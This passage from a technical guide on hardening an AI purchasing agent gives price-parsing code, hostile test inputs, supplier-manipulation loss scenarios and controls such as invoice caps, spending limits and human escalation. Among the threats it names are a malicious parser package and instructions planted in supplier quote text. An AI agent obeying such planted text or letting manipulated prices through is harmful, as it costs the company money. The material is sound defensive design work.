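CONTINENTAL = r"[0-9]{1,3}(\.[0-9]{3})*,[0-9]{2}"

def parse_price(text):
    """Return a price in cents, or raise ValueError."""
    if re.fullmatch(ENGLISH, text) or re.fullmatch(CONTINENTAL, text):
        return int(re.sub(r"[.,]", "", text))
    if re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]{1,3}", text):
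        return int(text) * 100
    raise ValueError("unknown price format")

def read_quote(message, now):
    """Return the total in cents, or raise an error."""
    if message["currency"] != "EUR":
        raise ValueError("quote is not in euros")
    age = now - datetime.fromisoformat(message["quoted_at"])
    if not timedelta(0) <= age <= timedelta(hours=24):
        raise ValueError("quote is too old or dated in the future")
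    total = parse_price(message["goods"]) + parse_price(message["freight"])
    if not 10_000 <= total <= 150_000:
        raise ValueError("total is outside 100 to 1,500 euros")
    return total
```

Both patterns require two decimal places, so deleting the points and commas leaves the price in cents. If the currency or the freight charge is missing, Python raises an error instead of filling in a value. The range check is in `read_quote`, which the company controls, so it still works even if a later version of the `parse_price` package is malicious.

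### Ambiguous and hostile inputs

The reviewer then runs both versions on awkward texts, with freight set to "0.00".

| Text in the goods field | Old code returns | New code returns |
|---|---|---|
| "1.250,00" | 1.25 | 1,250 euros |
| "1.250" | 1.25 | An error |
| "-980" | −980 | An error |
| "nan" | Not a number | An error |
| "price on request" | 0 | An error |
| "1 250,00" | 0 | An error |
| "1250.00" | 1,250 | An error |

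The last two texts are legitimate prices that the new code rejects. French suppliers often use a space as the thousands separator, and many APIs send numbers without one, such as "1250.00", which the old code read correctly. If a supplier uses one of these notations, the company should add it to the grammar, since each has only one sensible reading. The time check can also reject a legitimate quote, for example if C's clock runs a minute fast, so the company may want to allow a few minutes' difference.

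The tests also expose a gap in the new code. If C sends "0.00" for the goods and "300,00" for freight, the total of 300 euros passes the range check and C wins the order. A minimum for the goods price would close this gap, but C could still send a plausible price that is too low.

### A second source for the price

The company therefore compares the quote with other evidence before it pays. In Tao and Yin's experiments, checking again helped only when the new data was accurate, so a second call to `get_quote` isn't enough.

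The invoice also comes from C, but C gets paid only what it invoices and so has little reason to understate the amount. The check belongs inside `pay_invoice`, just before the payment:

```python
if payment_cents > quotes[supplier, invoice_number]:
    raise PaymentRefused("invoice exceeds quote")
```

Here `payment_cents` must be the exact amount about to go to the bank. If the check read the invoice with the old `parse_price`, it would compare 1.25 with 1.25 and approve a payment of 1,250 euros. The orchestrator should store the quotes itself, because a model that supplied them could repeat a false one.

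The invoice doesn't help if C quotes and invoices 950 euros and later sends a separate bill for 300 in freight. The company's own payment records might help, and they don't depend on C's API. Suppose the company last paid C 1,250 euros in total for the same goods. A quote of 950 is 24% lower, so a rule that refers any drop of more than 20% to an employee would catch it. The employee will sometimes have to look into a genuine discount, and the rule doesn't work for a new supplier with no payment history.

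### What happens when a check fails

The company has to decide in advance whether each failure stops the purchase, goes to an employee, or only lowers the spending limit.

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| A quote is unreadable, too old or out of range | Request it once more, then ask an employee |
| One quote is still missing and the goods are urgent | Continue with the other two and a limit of 1,100 euros |
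| A quote is more than 20% below the last total paid | Ask an employee |
| The invoice exceeds the quote | Refuse the payment |
| The reply from `pay_invoice` is unreadable | Refuse further payments until the bank confirms the outcome |

The employee should see the supplier's original text. The model should receive only a fixed message such as "No readable quote from C", because an error message that repeated C's text could expose the model to an instruction planted there.

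Continuing with two suppliers costs the company 60 euros if A's quote is the unreadable one. A malicious `parse_price` could also reject A's quote on purpose to favour C. The payment tool enforces the lower limit, which keeps the loss in that case to 120 euros.

### Records and triggers for a new review

The company records the hash of each function, the versions of Python and the installed packages, the contract with each supplier, the test results and the spending limit. The NSA also recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and, where feasible, a hash of the result. An investigator couldn't tell from a hash alone that C wrote "1.250,00", so the company should keep the text of each quote too.

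FlowHunt advises repeating the full checklist after significant changes to the server's code, tool registry, authentication or deployment environment, and when a new category of tools arrives. But a price parser can start to fail when none of these has changed. The company should add these triggers:

- a new supplier, country or currency,
- a supplier's notice that its API will change, or a wrong answer to a query with a known result,
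- a higher spending limit, or a new tool that uses the price,
- a sudden rise in refused quotes,
- an invoice that differs from its quote.

Few of these changes require a full review. A new supplier needs a contract and tests with its real quotes. For a higher limit, the company mainly needs to recalculate its possible losses.

### Losses and costs after each control

The table shows the loss per purchase in euros as the company adds each control to the previous ones, assuming C delivers the goods. In the last column, `parse_price` is malicious and works with C, as in the earlier worst case of 4,020 euros.

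| Latest control | C writes "1.250,00" | C quotes 940 and inflates its invoice | `parse_price` and C are both hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 4,020 | 4,020 |
| New parser | 0 | 4,020 | 4,020 |
| Total must lie between 100 and 1,500 | 0 | 4,020 | 4,020 |
| Invoice may not exceed the quote | 0 | 0 | 520 |
| Permanent payment limit of 1,100 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

Repairing the parser prevents the original loss but not the larger one, which C can cause even when the company's code has no faults. The range check changes nothing by itself, but the invoice rule lowers the worst case to 520 only when the range check is also in place.

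A permanent limit of 1,100 euros lowers the worst case, but every purchase above it then has to go to an employee. The temporary limit for missing quotes doesn't lower the worst case, because a hostile parser could return three plausible numbers and report no failure. Pinning the reviewed version of `parse_price` doesn't change the figures either, but it makes the outcomes in the last column much less likely.

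Even with every control in force, the company loses the full 940 euros if C quotes and invoices that amount but delivers nothing. Only paying after delivery would prevent that. If C later bills freight separately, the agent can't pay the second bill, because its capability allows only one payment. The bill goes to an employee, who can refuse it if C has confirmed in writing that its quotes include all charges.

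If the contracts, code and tests take a programmer and a bookkeeper ten hours in total, at 60 euros an hour, the review costs 600 euros and pays for itself once it has prevented three losses of 270 euros. That is a good investment for an agent that buys every week, but a company that buys these goods once a year would do better to have an employee compare the three quotes by hand.
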